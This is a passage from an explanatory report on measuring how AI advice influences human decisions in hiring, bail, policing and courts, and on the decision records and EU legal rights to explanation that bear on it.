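If a manager first estimates 40, sees a score of 70 and settles on 60, the weight is (60 − 40) / (70 − 40), or about 0.67, because the manager moved two-thirds of the way to the tool's score. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. This is the same weight *w* as in the earlier example, but the employer now calculates it from two recorded answers. If the manager in that example moved from rating our applicant 55 to 49 after seeing the tool's 42, the weight was 6/13, or about 0.46.

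The ratio is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. A manager who starts at 69, sees a 70 and ends at 72 gets a weight of 3. If a manager starts at exactly 70, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero, even though the matching score may have persuaded them to stop reading. Averages can also mislead. If half of the managers copy the tool and the other half ignore it, the average weight is 0.5, even though no manager moved halfway.

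When a person has more than one adviser, researchers have to estimate the weights from many answers at once. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people forecast figures for a city's services. When both a company AI and a personal AI gave advice, people gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecasts. In some rounds, participants had to take an extra step to consult the personal AI, and some did not try while others tried and failed. An employer that records a weight of 0 should therefore check whether the manager read and dismissed the advice or never saw it.

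The first answer is an imperfect substitute for *D*(0). As with the pathologists, some changes of mind may have nothing to do with the AI, so a careful experiment needs a group that answers twice without it. People may also be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to. In the product review experiment by Wang and colleagues, AI summaries had about twice as much effect on people when shown before the customer reviews as when shown after them. A manager who normally sees the 42 at the top of the application may be influenced more than a before-and-after test suggests.

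### Telling good influence from bad

A weight of 1 is ideal when the tool is right and harmful when it is wrong. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that take this into account. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 studies of reliance on AI advice, ten of which used these measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first judgments that people correct after receiving right advice.
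- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first judgments that people keep after receiving wrong advice.

The manager from the earlier example assessed 100 applications with a tool that was wrong about ten of them. Suppose the manager's first judgments were right 80% of the time, whether or not the tool was right:

| First judgment | Tool | Applications | Switches to the tool's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
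| Right | Right | 72 | None needed |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | None needed |

This manager's relative AI reliance is 8/18, or 44%, and their relative self-reliance is 4/8, or 50%. The tool raised the number of right decisions from 80 to 84.

The measures leave out the 74 applications on which the manager and the tool agreed from the start. An older approach, which another ten of the reviewed studies used, treats every match between a correct recommendation and the final decision as appropriate reliance. By that count, the manager would have relied on the tool appropriately in 80 of 90 cases, although the tool changed the manager's mind in only eight.

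Researchers need to report both of Schemmer's measures because one can rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with example cases corrected more of their own mistakes than people who saw explanations based only on features. But they also abandoned more right answers than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, and the second could be anywhere from 1% to 25%.

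A single combined figure can hide whether people catch an AI's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, so they had not become better at catching errors.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

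A manager can follow a tool too often, too rarely, or about the right amount but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these faults and defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which they go with the AI. Our manager disagreed with the tool 26 times and switched to its answer in 12 of those cases, so their reliance level was 46%.

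They then compare the person with an ideal decision maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. Suppose, for simplicity, that the applications contain enough information to settle every disagreement correctly. The ideal manager would follow the tool in 18 of the 26 disagreements and make 98 right decisions. An ideal manager limited to following the tool 12 times, as often as the real one did, would pick 12 cases in which it was right and make 92 right decisions, compared with the real manager's 84.

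The drop from 98 to 92 is the *reliance loss*, caused here by following the tool too rarely. The drop from 92 to 84 is the *discrimination loss*, caused by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that a perfect combination could add to the better of the two working alone, here 98 − 90 = 8. The losses are then 0.75 and 1.

The two losses need different remedies. Telling the manager that the tool is right 90% of the time might reduce the reliance loss, but it would do little to reduce the discrimination loss, because the manager needs to know *which* scores are wrong.

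Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than the ideal decision maker would have, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In a study of fake hotel reviews, by contrast, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little by consulting them. That experiment therefore had little chance of finding that people and AI together did better than the AI alone, whatever explanations the researchers tried.

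The ideal decision maker's performance is itself an estimate. For their main results, the researchers assumed that each experiment's data fully described the task, which overstates what anyone could achieve. A more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions. A bigger obstacle for employers is that this method, like Schemmer's measures, requires both first judgments and right answers. Employers have right answers only for applications that experts have already assessed, such as those in a seeded-error test.

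### How far the output determines the action

A measure by Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer needs neither first judgments nor right answers. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out to quantify how much a person contributes to what a person and a machine do together. For simple yes-or-no decisions, their measure of responsibility is

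*H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

where *X* is the person's action and *Y* is the output. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain event has an entropy of 0. *H*(*X*) is therefore how uncertain an observer is about the manager's decision before knowing the output, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is how uncertain they remain once they know it. The ratio is 0 if the output completely determines the action and 1 if it gives no clue to it.

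Suppose the tool recommends rejecting half of the applicants, and the manager departs from "reject" as often as from "interview". *H*(*X*) is then 1 bit. If the manager agrees with the tool 90% of the time,

*H*(*X*|*Y*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

so the manager's responsibility is 0.47. It falls quickly as agreement approaches 100%:

| Agreement with the tool | Responsibility |
| --- | --- |
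| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Two of the papers on the formula incorrectly expand its numerator as *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*X*), which is the uncertainty about the *output* once the action is known. The correct expansion is *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*). The two expressions are equal in this example only because the tool and the manager both split their answers evenly.

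The measure captures how independent a person's decisions are of the AI output, not how good the person's judgment is. A manager who ignores the applications and flips a coin gets the maximum score of 1. A manager who always does the opposite of what the tool recommends scores 0, because the output still determines every decision.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure in two experiments. Students acted as factory inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a system's classification. One system was right 69% of the time and the other 87%. The researchers also varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart, so that a student's own ability roughly matched one system or the other. The first experiment had 60 students. The second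 gave 30 students the harder task and compared two good systems, one of which flagged 65% of the sound items so as to miss almost no defects.

The study compared three kinds of responsibility. Theoretical responsibility is what a student would score by using the system as well as possible. Measured responsibility comes from what students did, and felt responsibility comes from their questionnaire answers.

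| Student and system | Theoretical | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harder task, weaker system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Harder task, better system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier task, weaker system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier task, better system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: better system | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: system that over-flags | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

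The measured values were close to the theoretical ones except when students with the harder task used the better system. Those students overestimated their own ability and took on far more responsibility than they should have. In the first experiment, they would have made better decisions by copying the light.

The students' sense of responsibility closely matched their measured responsibility, with a correlation of 0.94. This is the basis for the earlier observation that self-reports have some value, but the correlation is between six group averages, so it doesn't show that any one student knew how much the light had influenced them. The students also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which hiring managers never do. Their sense of responsibility depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed.

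A sensible worker can score 0. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated the measure for an operator in an Israeli dairy who starts cleaning a milk tank when an alert indicates that it is empty. About one alert in 4,000 is false. Even when the operator suspects that the tank still holds milk, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty, and climbing up to check delays production. The best policy is therefore to always obey the alert, which gives a responsibility of 0.

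Like the agreement rate, the measure can't distinguish a manager who copies the tool from one who reaches the same conclusions alone. To find out how much of the agreement the tool caused, an employer has to see what the manager decides without it.

### Withholding the output at random

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that measured how a risk assessment tool influenced a judge's bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, the judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or to require cash bail. The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a hearing or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated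 the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even.

Nobody could manipulate the case numbers, so the two groups of cases were alike apart from the printout. The decisions in the group without the printout are therefore an estimate of what the judge would have done in the other group without it. The analysis covered 1,891 cases from the first year.

At first sight the tool did nothing. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in the 943 cases without the printout and 705 in the 948 cases with it. But Ben-Michael and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, also compared the decisions with what the tool recommended in each case. Their counts give these rates:

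| | Judge did not see the printout | Judge saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set bail when the tool recommended bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Set bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Agreed with the tool overall | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The printout seems to have made the judge harsher with some people and more lenient with others, which left the total unchanged. An average effect of zero can therefore hide real influence. Imai and colleagues also found that, with the printout, the share of women released on a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%, though these differences could be due to chance.

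The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5% of cases when shown its printout and in 69.9% without seeing it, so the printout added only 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. Taken alone, the 75.5% could give the impression that the tool drove most of the decisions. The responsibility measure has the same problem. Calculated from the published counts, the judge's responsibility is 0.83 with the printout and 0.91 without it, although it should be 1 when the judge never saw the recommendation. The drop from 0.91 to 0.83 is a better guide to the tool's influence than either figure alone.

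Random withholding can also help establish whether the influence was good. This is normally very hard, because nobody learns how a person required to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because the withholding is random, the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well. If the judge releases fewer of these people on a signature bond in one group, the judge must be requiring bail from correspondingly more of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate the *difference* in the judge's error rate between the groups without knowing the error rate in either. They found no significant difference.

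The trial measured the influence of the whole printout, which also listed the person's age and criminal history, so the recommendation alone may have had less effect. On the other hand, a judge who sees the tool's scores in half of all cases may learn how it rates people and apply this to the other half. That would make the two groups more similar and hide some of the tool's influence. The researchers assume this didn't happen.

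Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

An employer could run the same kind of trial by hiding the tool's scores for a random half of the applications. This is easier to defend than showing managers false scores, since every applicant still gets a decision based on their real application. The main difficulty is getting enough applications. With 200 instead of 1,891, the standard error would be about 6 points, too large to distinguish an effect of the size found in Dane County from no effect.

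### From the average to one applicant

Someone who had to pay bail in Dane County would want to know whether the printout changed the decision in their own case. When the tool recommended bail, the judge set it in 51.6% of cases with the printout and 43.3% without it. If a recommendation of bail never made the judge more lenient, the printout changed the decision in about one in six of the cases where the judge saw the recommendation and set bail (8.3 of every 51.6). Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from one in six to all. Even a perfect trial with millions of cases would not narrow this range, because it never shows what the judge would decide for the same person both with and without the printout.

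The responsibility measure has the same limit because Douer and Meyer built it to help system designers predict a person's average contribution over many future decisions. They contrast it with an existing model for a single past event. That model gives each contributor a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contribution.

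This model handles the earlier case of the misread start date, in which a low score and a misleading summary were each enough for the manager to reject the applicant. If the summary had been correct, the score would have decided the case, so *N* is 1 and the score's responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the summary's responsibility is also 1/2. To use the model, however, the employer must already know what the manager would have done in each situation, which is usually what the employer is trying to find out.

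For a single applicant, a first judgment recorded before the manager saw the score comes closest to showing how much the score influenced the decision. That judgment exists only if the manager opened the application. In the earlier example, the manager never opened the 950 applications that the ranking excluded, so there is no first judgment for them and weight of advice can't be calculated.

To measure the ranking's influence, the employer has to have a person review some of the excluded applications. It could pick 50 of the 950 at random and ask the manager to judge them without seeing their scores. If the manager would have interviewed six of them, about 12% of the excluded applicants, or 114 people, probably missed an interview because of the ranking, assuming there was room to interview them all. With a sample of 50, the true share could be from about 5% to 24%.

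## What records show how a person used the output?

An employer that hides scores at random can learn how much its tool influences managers on average. But if our applicant asks about their own rejection, the employer has only what it stored about that application. This *decision record* consists of the output the manager saw, the steps they took and the reasons they gave.

Entries that software logs automatically, such as the time a manager opened a CV, are stronger evidence than the manager's own statements because they don't depend on the manager's memory or honesty. A typed assertion such as "I considered the whole application" may be true, but people recall their own reasons unreliably, so assertions alone can't settle a dispute about how the score affected the decision.

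| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System log | The tool gave this application a 42 | Whether anyone saw or used the 42 |
| Viewing and timing data | When the manager opened the CV and when the score appeared | Whether the manager read either |
| Time-stamped first judgment | What the manager entered before seeing the score | How much thought went into it |
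| Reasons for overrides | That the manager knowingly departed from the tool | Everything about the cases where they agreed |
| Reasons for every decision | Whether the manager could cite a fact from the file | Whether that fact led to the decision |
| Saved drafts with tracked changes | Which words the AI wrote and which the person changed | Whether the person checked the words they kept |
| Periodic audit | Patterns across many cases | What happened in one case |

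### Logs of the system and of the person

The AI Act requires logs mainly so that people can monitor the system. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record automatically, throughout its lifetime, events that help people identify risks or substantial modifications, or monitor the system in use. A log of inputs, scores, errors and software versions might meet this requirement without naming the manager who rejected our applicant.

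The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. The logs of these systems must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Similar entries for a hiring tool would show who reviewed the 42 and when, but the Act doesn't require them.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Each must keep only the logs it controls, so an employer whose tool runs on the provider's servers may hold very few logs unless its contract gives it access. The logging requirement applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

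The European Commission's *Article 86*, part of the same law, gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions. These logs are poorly suited to providing that explanation, because an employer could keep every log that Article 12 calls for and still not know what the manager did with the score.

Practical guidance goes further than the Act. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, users' changes and the times of events. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. They should instead be able to name the reviewer and show what that person may decide and what prompts them to intervene. Even that evidence would show only that someone could have reviewed our applicant's file.

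Viewing data is better evidence, but the order of events can mislead. Suppose the manager opened the application at 10:02, and the score first appeared at 10:07. The manager could already have had a good idea of the score at 10:02 if the software had sorted the list of applicants by score. The employer should therefore also store what the list looked like. Similarly, a first judgment shows what the manager thought without the score only if the software locked the entry before revealing the score and the manager hadn't learned it another way, such as from an email about the top candidates.

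### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Asking for a reason only when someone overrides the tool, as the Home Office reportedly does with its immigration tool, discourages overrides and distorts the record.

Suppose a manager reads 100 applications and disagrees with the tool about 20. The manager feels strongly about 12 of these, overrides the tool and writes down the reasons. In the other eight, the manager isn't sure enough to bother and accepts the tool's recommendation. The record contains 12 overrides and 88 agreements, although the manager agreed with the tool only 80 times. The eight unrecorded disagreements were probably close cases, where an explanation of the tool's role matters most. A provider that uses override reasons to improve its tool won't learn about them either.

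The recorded reasons also do little to help an auditor find rubber-stamping. The auditor would need to know what the manager did in the 88 agreements, but the manager did not have to write anything about those.

Asking managers every time which fact in the application mattered most fills this gap. Some will copy their answer from the tool's explanation, but an auditor can often spot this by comparing the two. If a manager cites a missing licence that the tool never mentioned, somebody probably looked at the file. A manager who repeats the tool's exact words, such as "short stays in previous jobs", may have read only that explanation.

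### Police reports in California

Axon's Draft One turns the audio from a police officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. Such reports play a key role in charging and sentencing, as KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) explains. The practice is spreading. Los Angeles has a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a drafting tool, and San Diego's police, whose policy had prohibited AI-written reports, began looking for one in July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026).

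California responded with Senate Bill 524, signed in October 2025. As AGORA's *California SB 524* sets out, when police use AI to write an official report, the law requires:

- a statement that they used AI, with the name of every AI program;
- the officer's signature, verifying that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true;
- the first AI draft, which the agency keeps for as long as the report;
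- an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio footage went into the report.

The statement must read, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence," so it doesn't show how much of the report the software wrote. The officer's signature is an assertion, and it doesn't show whether the officer checked the report against the footage or skimmed it.

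The software's first draft is much better evidence of how the officer used it. Suppose the officer's final report describes a man "reaching for his waistband". A defence lawyer who obtains the draft can see whether the software or the officer wrote that phrase, and then compare it with the video. If the officer added it, the lawyer can ask what they saw. If the software wrote it and the officer left it in, the lawyer still can't tell whether the officer agreed with it or didn't notice it.

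An earlier version of the bill, summarised by LegiPlex, would have made agencies keep every draft. Later amendments narrowed the audit trail and limited some provisions to first drafts, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025). As a result, if an officer has the AI rewrite its first draft and signs the second version, the differences between the stored draft and the final report will look like the officer's own edits.

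Fresno police told KVPR that Axon's Draft One already produced a disclosure and the required audit trail. They were still working with the company on how to preserve drafts, which show more about how an officer used the output.

SB 524 also doesn't require officers to write down what they remember before they read the draft. Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports* describes the American Civil Liberties Union's argument that officers should record their memories before an AI's account contaminates them. The ACLU opposes AI-drafted reports altogether. The written memory would serve as a first judgment. A lawyer could compare a few sentences written from memory with the AI draft and the signed report to trace where each claim first appeared.

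Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told police executives that they should be able to establish who wrote a report, whether anyone reviewed it and how the agency created it. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports his warning that officers may check the first few drafts closely, then stop after dozens of good ones. SB 524 provides useful evidence of who wrote a report and how, but it relies mainly on the signature as evidence of review.

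### Judges who disclose their use of AI

In January 2023, a Colombian appeal judge upheld an order that a health insurer exempt an autistic boy from copayments and cover his transport to therapy. His ruling included four questions he had put to ChatGPT, with its answers. One question was whether courts should grant such claims. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court examined whether the judge or ChatGPT had decided the case, and concluded that the judge had.

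The court relied on the order of the steps in the ruling and on the judge's testimony. In the ruling, the judge states his position, lists the relevant law, cites a very similar earlier case and reaches a conclusion, and only then announces that he will consult ChatGPT. He also testified that he had already made the decision by then.

The order of the ruling and the judge's testimony are weak evidence that he decided before consulting the AI. A ruling need not follow the order in which the judge worked, and in his testimony he was defending his own ruling. He may well have decided first, since the earlier case supports the same result, but a dated copy of the chat and a draft saved before it would have been far better evidence.

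The judge wrote that he had corroborated ChatGPT's information, but one answer attributed the exemption to a 2015 law that doesn't contain it. The court could find this error because he had printed the answers in full.

The court let the decision stand but found that the judge had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. It held that printing the questions and answers is not enough, because ChatGPT's answers depend on context. In the court's own tests, the answers varied depending on whether the person asking was described as a judge or a student. Under the court's criteria, judges should tell the parties that they used AI, explain the tool's abilities and limits, justify using it, and disclose what role its output played in the decision. They should not ask a general-purpose tool how to resolve a case.

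Christopher McNall, a UK tax judge, published a fuller account of his AI use in August 2025. In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), he had to decide which documents the tax authority, HMRC, should hand over to eleven taxpayers. He wrote that he had used AI mainly to summarise the documents, had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate, and had done no legal research with it. He added that the evaluation of the arguments was "entirely mine". He thought the case suited AI because he was deciding it on written submissions and did not have to judge any witness's honesty.

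This statement is more useful than a general admission of using AI because it names the task. The decision lists the five submissions McNall considered, so a taxpayer who suspects a summary left out an argument can look for that argument in McNall's reasons. But he didn't publish the summaries or say whether he read each submission before or after its summary, so a reader can't tell how much the summaries shaped his first impression.

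Without disclosure, people have to guess whether AI was used. A Mr Elsbury suspected HMRC of using AI to reject claims for research tax credits because its letters were so uniform, according to Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*. HMRC refused to confirm or deny this until a tribunal ordered it to answer. Uniform letters are poor evidence of AI use, since staff who copy from a template produce them too.

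From January 2027, California will require lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI in court documents. Benesch's *California's New AI Law* (2026) reports that the same law bars arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Someone who suspects that an arbitrator broke this rule will face the same difficulty as the Colombian court, because the ruling may not show what the arbitrator thought before consulting the AI.

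### Recording the whole process

A complete record of the manager's actions would still leave out who set the cutoff and why the employer bought the tool. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose that organisations make the whole process *reviewable* by keeping the records an outsider would need to assess it. Their proposal covers decisions people make using AI output as well as those software makes alone.

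The idea comes from English administrative law. Courts that review an official's decision mostly ask whether the official reached it properly, not whether it was right. For example, they check whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. They can often do this without an explanation of how a model works. Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages:

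| Stage | Steps | What our employer might record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement | Why it bought the tool, and its contractual right to the provider's logs |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Which past applications the provider used, and how it tested the scores |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Who set the cutoff, what the manager saw and did, and what letter went out |
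| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors found, and what the employer told applicants |

Cobbe and colleagues insist that records of the "use" step capture "what actually occurs", because daily practice often differs from written procedure. In the ICO's case study, for example, the training materials alone would not have shown that the manager only glanced at candidates rated red.

They also warn against recording everything, because too much detail can hide the entries that matter. But an incomplete record can lead investigators to the wrong fault. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. The framework doesn't specify which records meet that standard, and the paper doesn't test the framework in an organisation.

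The answerability test of Brännström and colleagues offers a way to choose among records, because different questions need different ones. An employer can tell a candidate what criteria it used if it has a description of the process. It needs a log of the candidate's case to work out what a recruiter based the score on, and logs of many cases to find out whether recruiters applied the criteria consistently.

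UK public bodies use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish information about an algorithmic tool, including its purpose and how staff use it to make decisions. The published record describes only the process and is the same for everyone the tool affects. A benefit claimant might learn from it that an official is supposed to review each score, but not whether an official reviewed theirs.

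Periodic audits examine many case records together. Suppose an auditor picks 50 rejections and finds that 40 of the reasons repeat the tool's wording, and that the manager never opened the CV in 35 of those 40 cases. One such case could be an oversight, but 35 suggest a habit. The auditor still wouldn't know how many of the tool's scores were wrong, so employers also need seeded-error tests.

### A specimen decision record

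Suppose our employer asks for a first judgment before it reveals the score. The applicant held their last job from March 2020 to June 2023, but the tool misread the start date as March 2023. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Evidence or assertion? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | The form and CV as submitted | Evidence of what the applicant sent |
| Tool and settings | Version 3.2; no cutoff; applicants listed in order of arrival | Evidence |
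| Files opened | Application at 10:02, CV at 10:03, nothing after 10:07 | Evidence of opening, not of reading |
| First judgment | "Interview", locked at 10:06 | Evidence of the entry and its time; an assertion that the manager meant it |
| Output shown | "42. Last job lasted three months. No professional certificate", at 10:07:00 | Evidence that this was on the screen |
| Final decision | "Reject", at 10:07:40 | Evidence |
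| Fact that mattered most | "Left last job after three months" | An assertion, but anyone can check it against the CV |
| Effect of the score | "None. I already had doubts" | Assertion |
| Confirmation of review | Ticked: "I have reviewed this application in full" | Assertion |
| Rejection letter | The AI draft and the manager's edits | Evidence of who wrote which words, not of why the manager decided |

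If the employer had kept only the last four fields, it would probably have told the applicant that the score made no difference. The other entries are strong evidence that it did. The manager changed "interview" to "reject" 40 seconds after the output appeared, without reopening the CV. The claim that mattered most to the manager was also false, since the job lasted more than three years. The error was in the tool's output but not in the CV, so the manager almost certainly got it from the tool.

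The manager may sincerely remember having doubts at 10:06, but the employer now knows enough to tell the applicant that the output probably changed the decision and that it contained a mistake.

If the first judgment had been "reject", the same record would have supported the manager's claim that the score changed nothing. If the application had ranked 870th and no one had opened it, most of the fields would be empty. The employer should keep that record too, because an empty "files opened" field is good evidence that nobody looked at the application, provided the software reliably logs every opening.

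This evidence is reliable only if nobody can alter the entries unnoticed. If the manager can change a first judgment after seeing the score, that entry becomes just another assertion. Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording who has accessed the records and what they did with them, which would help expose such changes.

### What records cost

The software can fill in most of the evidence fields, but the manager has to spend time on the written ones. If a first judgment and a reason take 30 seconds to enter, 1,000 applications add more than eight hours to the reading time. Sampling 100 applications at random, as suggested earlier, would cut this to 50 minutes, but our applicant would probably have no first judgment on record.

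Managers who are short of time will fill in forms without thinking. If "insufficient relevant experience" is the first option on a menu, it may become the recorded reason for hundreds of rejections. Free-text fields don't prevent this, because a manager can ask a language model to write a plausible reason for each rejection. These entries can be worse than blanks, since a court or an appeals assessor may mistake them for evidence of real review.

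A manager may also write a reason after the decision, or improve it after a complaint. The employer should allow this, because a later explanation can add something true, but should record when the manager wrote each version and keep all earlier versions. A reason written on the day of the decision deserves different weight from one written after a lawyer's letter, even if the wording is identical.

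Viewing logs let an employer monitor its staff as well as its decisions. It could rank managers by minutes per application, much as Cigna's scorecard counted the cases its doctors cleared. Managers would soon leave files open while doing something else, and the timings would lose most of their value as evidence. The employer could reduce this risk by using pooled timings for routine audits and looking at a named manager's log only when someone contests a decision. Managers may still write less candidly if they expect others to use the record against them.

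The records also contain a lot of information about the people the decisions are about, including hasty first opinions of them. Cobbe and colleagues warn that leaks could harm vulnerable people and that the stored data could interest police or surveillance programmes. California's law stops companies such as Axon from selling or sharing what police agencies give them, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. However, it lets the companies access processed data to improve their systems. The Colombian judge avoided part of this problem by keeping the boy's personal details out of his questions to ChatGPT.

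Deleting records early protects privacy but can destroy the only evidence an applicant could use, as the daily deletion of Chinook material did in Canada. A sensible compromise is to keep the full record until the deadline for challenging the decision has passed, and longer if the applicant challenges it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs may be too short if applicants have a year to complain.

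## What should the affected person be told?

An employer with the decision record in the last example could tell the applicant when the manager saw the score and what changed afterwards. The law usually requires less. EU law offers two main rights to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR mostly entitles people to an explanation of the system, while Article 86 of the AI Act concerns the system's role in a decision.

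### Article 86, phrase by phrase

The text published by the European Commission gives the right to people about whom a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. It omits the GDPR's word "solely", so the right also covers decisions a hiring manager makes based on that output. The Commission's summary on the same page refers to decisions "made by high-risk AI systems", which would exclude the manager's decisions, but the summary has no legal force.

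Article 86 is unclear about how much the output must have mattered. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, takes the article to cover AI roles "ranging from merely advisory to fully determinative". *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), an umbrella group for national consumer bodies, describes decisions based "mainly" on the output. Article 86 doesn't contain that word, and adding it could exclude an applicant for whom the score of 42 decided a borderline case. BEUC wants a broad right, so "mainly" is probably just loose phrasing.

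If the manager rejected the application over the missing licence before seeing the score, the decision was not based on the output, and Article 86 gives the applicant no right to an explanation. But the applicant can't know this unless the employer tells them. BEUC wants deployers that refuse an explanation to give reasons within a short, fixed time, which would solve this problem.

Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment tools, and it excludes those for critical infrastructure. As AlgoSoc points out, a system is also excluded if it qualifies for an exemption, such as the one for preparatory tasks. Providers make that assessment first, so if they get it wrong, applicants could lose their right to an explanation without knowing it.

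The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the wording is "they consider", the applicant doesn't have to prove discrimination before asking for the information that might reveal it.

The deployer has to answer, so the employer can't simply send the applicant to the provider. Article 86 sets no deadline or format for the answer.

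The explanation must cover "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". An employer could read this narrowly and tell every applicant, "Our tool scores applications, and a manager considers the score along with the CV." On a broader reading, the employer must explain how the score affected the decision about this particular applicant. The word "procedure" supports the narrow reading. But the article's title refers to individual decision-making, and the article's purpose, according to recital 171 of the Act, is to help people exercise their rights. The broader reading fits that purpose better, because the standard sentence wouldn't tell the applicant whether to challenge the score or the manager's judgment.

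The employer must also explain "the main elements of the decision taken", not just the tool's output. If the manager relied on both the score and the missing licence, the explanation must mention the licence, even though the tool did not use it.

There are two exceptions. EU or national law can restrict the right for particular uses of AI, and Article 86 applies only "to the extent that" other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a separate right to an explanation. That right applies whenever automated processing is involved in the credit assessment, and it covers the effects of the processing on the decision, so borrowers may lose little if Article 86 doesn't apply.

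### What the GDPR requires

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (case C-203/22), describes her attempts to find out why. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal. It claimed that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

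An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the affected woman needed the data about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union found that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and why it produced its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Sending a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different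 data would have changed the result.

This advice suits decisions that software makes alone. If a manager decides, such a counterfactual is true only of the score.

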